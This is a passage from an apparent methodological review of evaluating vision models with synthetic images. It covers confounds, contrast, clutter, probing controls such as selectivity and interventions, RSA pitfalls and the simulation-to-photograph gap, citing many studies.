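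The audit computes a statistic, *F*, for each factor. *F* is close to 1 when the factor has no effect on the error. It was 45.9 for orientation but only 2.1 for horizontal position. With 5,000 test images, an *F* of 2.1 is statistically significant, but horizontal position on its own accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in the error, compared with about 27% for orientation.

A network that answers using only position shows why the test has so little to detect. The table gives the network's accuracy for each combination.

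| | Left | Middle | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Ellipse | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Heart | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Position determines every answer, but average accuracy is the same for all three positions and all three shapes. A test of one factor at a time compares only these averages, so it shows no effect. All the variation in accuracy comes from the interaction of shape and position. That interaction can be tested directly, but it is simpler to score images separately according to whether their position matches the training pairing. The network in the table would score 100% on the images that match and 0% on those that don't.

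On balanced images, the *F* for position would be about 1 both in a network that ignores position and in one that uses nothing else. After further training, the *F* of Sarkar's network fell from 2.1 to 1.0, which the preprint takes as evidence that the shortcut was gone. But the rise in accuracy is better evidence that the training removed the shortcut.

How much the original network relied on position is also uncertain. It scored perfectly on the training images, but so would a network that used only shape. On balanced images it scored 49.9%, well above the 33% that a rule using only position would score. It also averaged each feature map over the whole image before classifying the object, which makes position harder to use. Much of its error may have come from unfamiliar orientations.

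Sarkar then compared ways of repairing the network with 3,000 extra images.

| Extra training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted at the two faults, with a penalty for feature differences within matched pairs | 75.1% |
| Targeted at the two faults | 79.0% |
| Random, from the balanced set | 82.4% |
| Random, from the balanced set ("domain randomization") | 85.1% |

Random images worked better than the targeted ones. The preprint treats the random images as an ideal reference because they come from the full balanced set, but anyone with the generator can produce them. The advantage is small, since the targeted images are only 3.4 points behind the weaker of the two random methods, which themselves differ by 2.7 points. Still, the experiment does not support using targeted images to repair a model, and the audit may be more useful for explaining a failure.

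The claim that eight images are enough to audit five factors also needs qualifying, because the eight-image design has aliasing and the preprint's audits didn't use it. They used 5,000 images in this experiment and 400 in another on scene segmentation. In the segmentation experiment, the *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 after a repair, although the network's overall score was then 0.998 out of 1. *F* is a ratio, so it can be very large even when the errors are negligible. An audit should therefore report the size of the errors along with *F*.

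### Factors that the drawing code links

Balancing the list of settings doesn't help if the drawing code links two factors. Sarkar deliberately used a generator in which the style setting also changed the object's size. The table gives the drawn size in pixels, measured from centre to edge.

| Size label | Clean style | Rough style | Sketchy style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Medium | 12 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
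| Large | 16 | 20.8 | 12.6 |

A small rough object is larger than a medium sketchy one. Even if a model encoded the drawn size perfectly, two cut-offs separating small, medium and large would classify at most seven of the nine combinations of size and style correctly. A researcher might conclude that the model encoded size poorly, when the labels were wrong. Measuring the drawn objects would reveal the link between style and size, since the average sizes for the three styles are 12, 15.6 and 9.5 pixels. The designer can then correct the drawing code or use the measured size as the label.

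Links between an object's material and its shape are harder to notice in rendered scenes. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) is a version of CLEVR in which each object and background has one of 60 materials, such as brickwork, rock or woven metal. To make the materials look real, the program also moves points on the object's surface, which raises bumps, distorts the shape or opens holes. Changing a cube's material can therefore change its outline. A probe might identify the material from the outline, and a model that fails to find a rocky cube might have trouble with its shape rather than its texture. Rendering the deformed object once with its texture and once in plain grey would separate the effects of shape and texture.

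The factors themselves can also be linked. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) points out that orientation and shape in dSprites are not independent dimensions, because each shape has its own symmetry. Averaging orientation scores over all three shapes therefore mixes tasks of different difficulty.

Saving the images can also create a link between shape and compression. In controlled experiments, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that vision encoders became more sensitive to traces of image compression and camera type as these traces correlated more strongly with the classes in the training images. A researcher who renders the squares in one session and the circles in another, with different compression settings, could create the same kind of correlation without seeing any difference. Saving all images in the same lossless format avoids this problem.

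### Colours that fade into the background

Colour can change how visible an object is. In Chung and Kim's images, for example, the yellow shapes nearly match the grey background. Lightness in the CIE LAB colour space, which approximates perceived brightness on a scale from 0 to 100, can reveal such cases. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) measures how clearly the main content of a picture stands out by the difference in average lightness between the foreground and the background. The table applies this measure to the six colours on the original grey and on two other backgrounds.

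| Colour | Difference from the grey | Difference from white | Difference from black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| Cyan | 7 | 26 | 74 |
| Green | 16 | 35 | 65 |
| Red | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Purple | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| Blue | 44 | 63 | 37 |

Cyan is almost as close to the grey as yellow is. The simpler brightness formula puts cyan 42 units from the grey on a scale of 255, so a designer who used only that formula would probably miss the similarity. A black background would suit these colours better, since all of them are at least 37 points from it.

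A model doesn't necessarily have the same difficulties as a person, because its input has separate red, green and blue channels, and in the blue channel the yellow has a value of 60 and the grey a value of 200. The lightness table identifies colours that might cause trouble, but the researcher has to test whether the model misses them, for instance by asking whether the image contains any object. If the model detects yellow squares less reliably than blue ones, a lower shape score for yellow is to be expected.

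*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) tested how well VLMs read single words in different shades of grey. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of contrast, and that range differed between models. If the same is true of shapes, two colours that both look visible to the designer could produce very different accuracy in one model and similar accuracy in another. It is therefore worth testing each model at several contrast levels.

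Drawing a black outline around every shape, as Salazar and colleagues did on a white background, gives all the shapes edges with the same contrast against the background, whatever their fill colour. The fills still differ in contrast, so the method suits tests of shape and position better than tests of colour.

Recolouring is another partial remedy. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the hue of objects in photographs to red or blue while keeping their saturation, their "value" and all other pixels the same. This works well for making matched pairs, but "value" is the largest of the three colour channels, not brightness. Pure red and pure blue have the same value, yet their brightness is 76 and 29 out of 255. A model could therefore be responding to brightness as well as hue.

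The choice of background also affects the features directly. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) used photographs to compare how accurately the colours of objects and backgrounds can be decoded from different encoders. Object colour was decoded more accurately than background colour from encoders trained with language, but the two were decoded almost equally well from masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Changing the background to make a yellow object visible may therefore change a masked autoencoder's features about as much as changing the object's colour would. All the colours in a comparison should be shown on the same background, and the comparison can then be repeated on a second one.

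### What grey images still reveal about colour

Converting images to greyscale may not remove all colour information from a test. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as yellow for bananas, and grouped the colours into ten categories. They converted the pictures to greyscale, then spread out the brightness values in each one so that overall brightness would reveal less about the original colour. They trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from the features of five vision encoders. They tested the probes only on kinds of object that had not appeared in the probes' training, so the probes could not simply memorise that bananas are yellow.

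| Input to DINOv2 (base size) | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Colour pictures | 77.0% |
| Greyscale | 48.6% |
| Greyscale with adjusted brightness | 43.8% |
| Always answering "white", the most common colour | 14.0% |

Adjusting the brightness lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, so most of the remaining information must come from something other than brightness. The other four encoders also did better than the baseline. As a control, the researchers also converted pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. Probes could hardly recover the colour shown in the original picture, but they could still recover the object's typical colour. This is good evidence that the conversion had removed the visible colour and that the probes relied on the kind of object.

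A second set of probes predicted the object's identity. In the later layers of four of the encoders, the predicted colour matched the typical colour of the predicted object in about 55% to 65% of cases. The link with object identity is therefore strong but incomplete. Texture or material could explain some of the remaining cases, since fur and metal typically have different colours. The probes had not been trained on the test objects, so identity presumably helps because those objects resemble ones in the training set. For example, a grey banana shares features with other yellow fruit.

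The effect also appears in the answers of VLMs. Chen and colleagues showed three of them the grey pictures and asked what colour each object was. Molmo correctly answered grey for 23.4% of the objects, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9%. A colour test with familiar objects may therefore measure what a model has learned about their usual colours rather than what it gets from the image. Circles and squares are safer because they have no typical colour. A designer who needs familiar objects can show each one in every colour, so that its identity no longer predicts the answer.

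### Clutter behind the object

Background clutter can distort a test even when it is unrelated to the correct answer. For example, a white square 80 pixels wide might sit on a canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, in front of vertical black and white stripes that are each 8 pixels wide. The stripes add about 5,200 pixels of visible edges, while the square's whole outline is only 320 pixels long. The outline also disappears wherever it meets a white stripe, which always hides half of the top and bottom edges, or 80 pixels. If the left and right sides are inside white stripes, another 160 pixels disappear, leaving a quarter of the outline visible. Moving the square 8 pixels sideways puts both sides inside black stripes and makes three quarters of the outline visible. A model might therefore seem to recognise squares only at certain positions, even in a full factorial design. Shifting the stripes at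 random in each image, or using many different backgrounds, stops the visibility of the outline from depending systematically on the square's position.

To find out whether position or clutter lowers a score, researchers have to vary them separately. *StarWM* (2026) has versions of a simple shape task in which the shape stays in one place on a plain background, moves around on a white background, or moves around in front of video frames. Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of movement, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of clutter. Researchers can also run the model on the backgrounds alone. If a probe can predict the shape from a background without the shape in it, shape and background are correlated.

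An early test of background clutter also varied colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained models to compress images into ten numbers and reconstruct them. The images showed dSprites shapes either on random noise or on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* with a random shift in colour. The models ignored the noise and reconstructed the shapes reasonably well, but they lost the shape information when the background was the painting.

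Clutter is only one cause of the difference. To draw a shape on the painting, the program inverted the background pixels, so a pixel with value *v* on a scale from 0 to 1 became 1 − *v*. The contrast with the original is |1 − 2*v*|. A dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.9 and stands out, but a middle grey of 0.5 doesn't change. The object's colour therefore depended on the background, and parts of the shape could vanish into it. The background also fills most of the image, so a model trained to reconstruct pixels reduces its error more by reproducing the painting accurately than by reproducing the shape. The observation rests on little evidence. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports that the researchers inspected reconstructions from one randomly chosen model per dataset.

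Karazija and colleagues separated the effects of clutter more carefully. They tested models that learn to divide a scene into objects without labels, using versions of their images with texture only on the objects or only on the background. In a camouflage version, the objects and the background had the same material. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, and averaged over the regions. The table gives the results for four of the ten models.

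| Model | No texture (CLEVR) | Textured objects | Textured background | Both textured | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 60% | 26% | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| DTI | 49% | 36% | 39% | 34% | 28% |
| IODINE | 45% | 24% | 40% | 29% | 18% |
| MONet | 31% | 39% | 24% | 20% | 11% |

Texture on the objects hurt GNM and IODINE more than texture in the background did. This fits the team's explanation that many of the models grouped pixels by colour, which works when each object is a single colour. MONet shows the opposite pattern, but its CLEVR score varied by about 15 points between training runs, so the comparison is weak. GNM scored 53% when every scene had the same mossy grass behind the objects and 42% when the background varied. A model can learn a detailed background that never changes, so a test with one cluttered background is weak evidence about clutter in general.

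These results are dated, because all the models learned by reconstructing synthetic scenes. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) describes a later method that learned from COCO photographs and was applied to ClevrTex without further training. It reports good segmentations, illustrated with example images, but also difficulties in very crowded scenes. Comparisons between such methods also depend on the score used. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) points out that one common score weights regions by their area, so it mainly reflects how well a method segments the background. A method could score well and still miss small objects.

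Other recent results suggest that texture alone does not seriously hinder strong encoders. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, probes trained on photographs worked almost as well on randomly textured images as probes trained on such images, at least for the strongest models. Cui and colleagues repeated their probes for the order of objects with photographs as backgrounds instead of plain white, and the background tokens still encoded the order. Changing the background in this way is a useful check for any result that comes from plain images.

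A network can be sensitive to clutter without having learned a shortcut. In the segmentation experiment above, Sarkar found that background complexity had by far the largest effect on the network's errors (*F* = 89.8). Sarkar called this a shortcut, but all 500 training scenes had plain backgrounds, so the background could not have predicted anything. The network had never been trained on a textured background. Adding training scenes with varied backgrounds is the right remedy here, and it raised the score from 0.948 to almost exactly 1.

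When objects hide one another, more training may not help, because the information is missing from the image. Designers can prevent this by limiting visibility and overlap in the image generator, as in *EditCLEVR* (2026). This dataset has 20,000 pairs of scenes with three to six objects, and the changes between paired scenes are balanced over four factors. If a model misses a change, researchers can at least rule out that the object was almost completely hidden.

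## When does a successful probe show that the model represents the property?

Suppose a generator places a white square, 10 pixels wide, at random positions on a black canvas and varies nothing else. If each pixel has a weight equal to its column number divided by 100, the weights of the white pixels add up to the horizontal position of the square's centre. A linear probe fitted to the raw image could therefore predict position perfectly without any vision model, so a perfect score on a model's features would be no evidence that the model had computed anything.

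Varying the size, colour and background stops this particular formula from working. But even in a perfectly balanced dataset, it may be possible to calculate a property from a few measurements of the image, and the probe may be doing that calculation itself.

### Viewing direction without moving objects

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested whether eight pretrained models encode the direction from which a camera views two objects. Each scene shows a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor, with one light and cast shadows. For each camera position, the renderer adjusts the zoom and aim to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels, so their position in the image gives no information about the viewing direction. The apparent size of each sphere, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor do change.

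The 48 scenes differ in the size and spacing of their two spheres. The camera follows six circles and four ellipses around each pair. Ding fitted linear probes on 33 scenes, using only views from the circles, and tested them on eight other scenes. The probes predict the cosine and sine of the angle from features averaged over a small square inside each sphere. Random guessing would be off by 90 degrees on average.

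For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network whose only input was a set of measurements, such as the area and centre of each sphere's outline and the area, offset and spread of each shadow. It did not receive the image or any model's features.

Some parts of the ellipses lie close to the training cameras and others far away. Ding counted a view as within the training range if the nearest training camera was less than a quarter of the spheres' separation away, and as outside it if that camera was at least half the separation away. The table gives the average error in degrees for five of the models. PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 generate images from text.

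| Input to the decoder | Training paths | New paths, within range | New paths, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| PixArt-α | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| CLIP | 2.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 3.6 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| PixArt-α's input, before its first layer | 28.9 | 30.6 | 92.1 |

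Within the range, the measurements work as well as the best models' features, so a low error there is little evidence of what a model represents. Outside it, the network that uses the measurements has an error of 63 degrees, while seven of the eight models have errors between 6 and 8 degrees. The features of those seven must contain the direction in a form that a simple rule can extend to new camera positions.

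Outlines and shadows may still be sufficient outside the range. Small networks often extrapolate badly, and someone who worked out the geometry by hand might do better with the same measurements. Ding also points out that the outside views are new to the probe, but the models may have seen similar ones in pretraining.

### Cylinders and household objects

The result for spheres doesn't hold for every shape. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, DINOv2's error within the range fell from 2.6 to 1.2 degrees, but its error outside it rose from 6.8 to 54.6 degrees. PixArt-α's error outside the range rose to 67.8 degrees. Both models also had large errors outside the range on cubes whose faces lined up with the pair (69.5 and 34.3 degrees).

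Ding's explanation is that the top of a cylinder and the faces of such a cube are reliable cues to direction among the training cameras, but also change with the camera's height. Consistent with this, when cubes were turned at a different angle to the pair in each scene, so that their faces couldn't serve as a consistent cue, the errors outside the range were lower, at 31.7 degrees for DINOv2 and 9.8 for PixArt-α. But every view outside the range also has a camera elevation that no training view from a similar direction has, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new position from that of a new elevation.

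The results for scanned household objects are weaker still. Each scene had a different pair, turned at random and rendered with realistic lighting.

| Input to the decoder | Within range | Outside range |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Masked autoencoder | 11.9 | 21.8 |
| SigLIP | 21.4 | 46.5 |
| DINOv2 | 10.4 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 24.5 | 56.1 |
| PixArt-α | 22.7 | 94.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.2 | 107.7 |
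| Measured outlines and shadows | 49.4 | 42.2 |

Outside the range, five of the seven models did worse than the measurements, but this comparison means little because the measurements no longer worked within the range either. Averaging the features over a larger square reduced DINOv2's error outside the range to 28.2 degrees but didn't help PixArt-α. The good extrapolation with spheres is therefore not a general property of these models' features, or at least not one that a linear probe fitted on 33 scenes can use.

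Ding also reversed the probe, predicting features from direction, to test whether they change with direction in the same way in every scene. For spheres, the cosine and sine of the angle explained 71% of the variation along a camera path in PixArt-α and 87% in Stable Diffusion 3. But Stable Diffusion 3 had the least accurate probe outside the range, so a close fit doesn't guarantee that a probe will extrapolate. For the scanned objects, no model had a substantial pattern common to all pairs. Ding notes that a pattern within one scene is expected anyway, because any feature that changes smoothly as the camera circles the objects will partly follow a cosine and a sine.

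### Changing the code inside the model

To find out whether PixArt-α uses this code, Ding edited each sphere's features at the seventh of the model's 28 layers, removing the two directions that vary with the viewing direction. Ding then applied probes fitted on unedited features to later layers to see whether they could recover the viewing direction.

| Edit at the seventh layer | Error at the eighth layer | Error at the last layer |
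|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Remove the direction code | 36.6 | 13.1 |
| Remove six other directions with similar variance | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Reverse the direction code | 95.2 | 28.8 |
| Shift the features equally far along random directions | 27.1 | 11.0 |

Removing the code did much more harm than removing other features with as much variance, even though removing those features disturbed the model's output almost four times as much. This is good evidence that later layers use the code. Ding concludes that the direction information in later layers passes largely through the code, which seems too strong. At the last layer, the error after removal was only 13.1 degrees, so most of the information must have reached that layer some other way. It may have come from the rest of the image, because Ding edited only the tokens inside the two squares.

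The code also did not control the view in the picture. Ding had PixArt-α regenerate rendered scenes with the code held at a value for a view turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed, but the view turned by at most 7 degrees. These results come from the eight of 16 renderings that the model could reproduce faithfully without an edit.

In another experiment, Ding adjusted the image during generation to make a probe predict a new camera direction. In some runs the probe's output came within 10 degrees of the target, but the spheres had only changed colour and the camera had not moved. A probe that is accurate on ordinary renderings can therefore be completely wrong about an image adjusted to change its output. Ding suggests that the model sets the viewpoint using cues across the floor, shadows and background, which an edit to the spheres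 barely affects.

### Controls and what they rule out

Each control tests a different explanation for a probe's success.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Input readout | Fit the same probe to the pixels or the model's input | The property was just as easy to read before the model processed the image |
| Measurement baseline | Fit a decoder to a few measured quantities | Those measurements are enough for the score |
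| Untrained network | Fit the same probe to a copy with random weights | The architecture produces the score without training |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels to the images at random | Overfitting or faulty scoring produces the score |
| Control task | Give each object a fixed random label | The probe memorises which label goes with which object |
| Held-out range | Test factor values beyond those used for fitting | The probe's rule works only within the fitted range |
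| Intervention | Change the features and measure the effect | The model carries the information but doesn't use it |

The input readout has to receive the same information as the model. Ding's input readout was far less accurate than the probes on later layers, but it used only the squares inside the spheres, which contain no floor or shadow. In later layers, the features of those squares can include information from the whole image, so some of the improvement may come from collecting that information rather than from computing a direction. A probe on the whole input would be a fairer comparison.

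Probing an untrained copy of the model as a control would also help, since random weights can collect information from other parts of the image too. Ding reports no such control. A probe on random weights can score fairly close to one on the trained model, as happened with the DINOv3 probes for the coordinates of people and animals.

Shuffling the labels is the weakest control because it removes the link between the images and the labels, whatever cue that link depends on. In Ding's experiment, shuffling reduced the reversed probe's *R²* from 0.71 to zero, which makes a statistical accident unlikely. But the network that used only outlines and shadows would also pass this control, as would a probe that recognises digits by a texture paired with them.

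### Can the probe simply memorise?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a more demanding control for language models. The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same list and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

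*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

The features came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well by memorising words. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe even without a general code for word types.

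The same reasoning applies to comparisons with untrained networks. A linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The probe may have relied more on the identity of the words, so the similar scores don't show that training added nothing.

A control task for images could give each of NORB's 50 toys a random label from the five categories. A probe trained on some photographs of each toy and tested on the rest could memorise these labels. NORB prevents this by using different toys for the test. A probe can't predict random labels for new objects, so a good score on the real categories can't come from memorising individual objects. Testing on new objects is simpler than a control task, and a generator makes it easy if the researcher has enough 3D models. However, it doesn't stop the probe from calculating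 the property itself, as Ding's measurements show.

Some papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but points out that a lookup table with no learned weights could solve the control task for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored lowest on selectivity, while its other evidence pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since features that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described given the features, and reports that probes evaluated this way don't need tuning for selectivity.

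Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, but when there is a confound, high selectivity doesn't reliably show that the features encode the property. If every class has its own texture, a probe can predict the class from the texture without memorising individual images, so its selectivity may be high even if the features don't encode the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the features encode the property, which goes too far in such cases.

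Researchers usually defend probing on the grounds that a linear probe measures what is easy to extract, which is worth knowing even if the pixels already contain the information. Hewitt and Liang's results support using linear probes, which were among their most selective. Other researchers defend more flexible probes because a model might encode a property in a way that no linear probe can recover. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the flexible probes were still more accurate after tuning for selectivity. A researcher can reasonably use both kinds, but flexible probes need stronger controls.

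For images, the most convincing result would be a probe on the trained model that outperforms probes on the input, the measurements and an untrained copy of the model, both on new objects and outside the fitted range. That would justify saying that training made the property easy to read from the model. Showing that the model uses the property also requires an intervention that tests that specific claim. Ding's edits support the claim that later layers use the direction code, but not the claim that the code sets the viewpoint of the picture.

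### People and models with similar scores

Comparing a model with people creates a similar problem, because the same score can come from different methods. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with generated line drawings. Each image contains several short distracting lines and a main outline of three to nine straight segments, which is either closed or open. People identified the closed outline 88% of the time. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on these drawings was right 99.95% of the time.

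The network did well on many new versions of the drawings, including some with curved outlines, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines had a different colour or thickness. Its successes therefore don't show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

A BagNet trained on the task still reached almost 90%, even though it can use only squares of 33 by 33 pixels and so can't follow an outline around the image. Every segment of the distracting lines was at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a free end usually meant that the main outline was open. When the distracting lines included shorter segments, the BagNet failed but the ResNet-50 still did well. The ResNet-50 therefore didn't rely mainly on this cue, and it's unclear what it did use. The BagNet's success still shows that the original task didn't require a model to follow the outline.

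Poor scores can also mislead. Earlier studies found that convolutional networks could learn spatial rules, such as whether a small shape is in the middle of a larger one, but struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same. One study, whose networks had at most six layers, suggested that such comparisons might require feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, on 28,000 images per problem. It scored above 90% on all 23 problems, according to an earlier report of the experiment by Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019), *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*. With only 1,000 images, same-different problems were still harder than spatial ones, but people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the test, so this isn't evidence of a basic difference between networks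 and people either.

The third example concerns the smallest piece of a photograph that people can recognise. An earlier study cropped and blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share who recognised it dropped by 0.71 at the last step, whereas the drop for computer models on the same pieces was only 0.14. Funke and colleagues instead used the smallest pieces that a BagNet could recognise, and its drop was 0.99. The original difference therefore came at least partly from testing the models on pieces chosen for people. The drops of 0.71 and 0.99 aren't directly comparable, because the first is in the share of people who recognised the object and the second is in the network's confidence, which can be extreme even when the evidence is modest.

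### Comparing patterns of similarity

A network's features and a monkey's neurons have no units in common, so researchers often compare them indirectly. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they present the same images to both systems. For each system, they calculate how different the responses to each pair of images are, often as one minus their correlation. The RSA score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of differences.

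Two systems can get a high similarity score without responding to the same property. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one system that responds only to how a surface reflects light and another that responds only to shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, while dogs are neither. Suppose the first system gives the balloon, bulb and dog values of 9, 8 and 1 for gloss, and the second gives them 10, 9 and 3 for roundness. Both systems rank these objects in the same order, but they would rank them differently if a matt ball (gloss 1, roundness 10) and a toy car (gloss 6, roundness 3) replaced the balloon and dog.

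| Pair | Difference in gloss | Difference in roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon and bulb | 1 | 1 |
| Balloon and dog | 8 | 7 |
| Bulb and dog | 7 | 6 |
| Ball and bulb | 7 | 1 |
| Ball and car | 5 | 7 |
| Bulb and car | 2 | 6 |

In the first set, both systems rank the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. In the second set it is −0.5, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the images a modulation effect.

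One experiment produced the mimic effect in real networks by adding a coloured pixel to each image in a set of small photographs from ten classes. The pixel's location indicated the class. Networks trained on these images classified them perfectly but were near chance without the pixel, while a normally trained network ignored it. When similar classes had pixels close together, the RSA score between the pixel-trained and normally trained networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. When the locations were unrelated to class similarity, the score was much lower.

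The same manipulation worked with recordings from macaque IT cortex. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, even though the monkeys had seen the pictures without the patches. But the researchers had chosen the patch locations to fit the monkeys' data, so this experiment shows only that such a match is possible.

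An experiment with human brain data is more realistic, because the team didn't use those data to choose where to put the pixels. They put the pixels for people and animals close together and those for objects further away, and grouped the faces and bodies in a similar way. This was enough for the score to match that of a normally trained network. Many real properties, such as colour or texture, could follow the same grouping. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable, not just possible. Their evidence better supports calling them plausible, since they planted the confound and acknowledge that they don't know whether a confound explains any published result.

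Defenders of RSA see an advantage in comparing models without regard to the underlying code. According to Dujmović and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that later stages of processing can depend on how responses are arranged relative to one another, whichever neurons carry them. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation gets its meaning entirely from its relations to others. On that view, two systems with the same pattern of similarities represent the images alike by definition, even if one responds to gloss and the other to shape. But the modulation effect is still a problem for this view, because the patterns may match on one set of images and not on another. Finding out whether a model uses shape also still requires a different test.

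Dujmović and colleagues don't reject RSA, but they recommend using more varied images and comparing a system's table with tables calculated from specific hypotheses, such as brightness. Generated images suit this well because the designer can choose them so that different hypotheses predict different tables. In a full factorial set with ten shapes and ten levels of gloss, a table that records only whether two images differ in shape has a correlation of −0.1 with one that records only whether they differ in gloss. A system that responds only to gloss would therefore match the shape table poorly.

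## Do results on synthetic images hold for photographs?

Suppose a VLM can't tell whether a red square is at the top left or the top centre of a black canvas. The model may be unable to locate objects precisely, or it may have seen few lone squares on black in training and would have no trouble locating a dog in a garden. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so testing more squares can't show which is correct.

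Critics of synthetic tests prefer to attribute models' errors to unfamiliar images. *SpatiaLab* (2026), which asks VLMs spatial questions about real-world images, argues that synthetic benchmarks lack the complexity of real scenes and leave a large gap between simulation and reality. *What's in Common?* (2025) gives this view some support. The VLMs it tested generally did worse on synthetic images than on photographs, even though the scenes were equally complex. The paper suggests that some of the synthetic images were unlike the models' training data, such as those with green marble backgrounds or a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

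Defenders reply that a model with a concept such as "left" should be able to apply it to any object it can recognise. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six VLMs on three geometric transformations. The models did well on natural images but much worse on sketches, symbols and unfamiliar scripts, and the paper concludes that they have no basic grasp of geometry. But the critics would predict the same results, because sketches and unfamiliar scripts are probably also rarer in training data.

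If the style of the images causes a failure, the failure should disappear when researchers show the same arrangement realistically. If the model lacks the ability, it should also fail on photographs, at least where no shortcut gives the right answer. Photographs contain extra cues that allow such shortcuts. For example, distant objects usually appear higher in a photograph, so a model that can't judge depth may still answer most questions about depth correctly.

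### The same scenes, simulated and real

The most direct way to measure the domain gap is to produce each scene both in simulation and in reality. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) did this with the MPI3D dataset. A robotic arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras inside a closed box. The objects had six shapes, six colours and two sizes, and the box had three background colours. The arm's two joints each had 40 positions, and photographing every combination from all three cameras gave 1,036,800 images. The dataset also includes two renderings of every scene, one simplified and one so realistic that people can hardly tell it from the photograph.

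They then trained 270 models, without labels, to compress the images into a few numbers, ideally one for each factor. Models trained on simulated images did poorly on the photographs, even when the simulation was the realistic one. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) later tested its method on the same data, using a score that measures how well single numbers correspond to single factors. A model trained and tested on the realistic simulation scored 0.95, and one trained and tested on the photographs scored 0.96, but a model trained on the simulation scored only 0.49 on the photographs. Images that look real to people can therefore differ from photographs in ways that affect a model's performance.

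Comparisons between models transferred better. The model that did best in simulation beat a randomly chosen one on the photographs 72% of the time with the realistic renderings and 78% with the simplified ones, compared with 50% if the simulation had been uninformative. More realism didn't make the simulation more useful for choosing a model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because each model had learned from only one small world, whereas current encoders learn from millions or billions of varied images. But *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports a similar pattern for city scenes. VLMs had lower agreement scores on 50 photorealistic renderings than on 50 photographs, but their ranking was the same.

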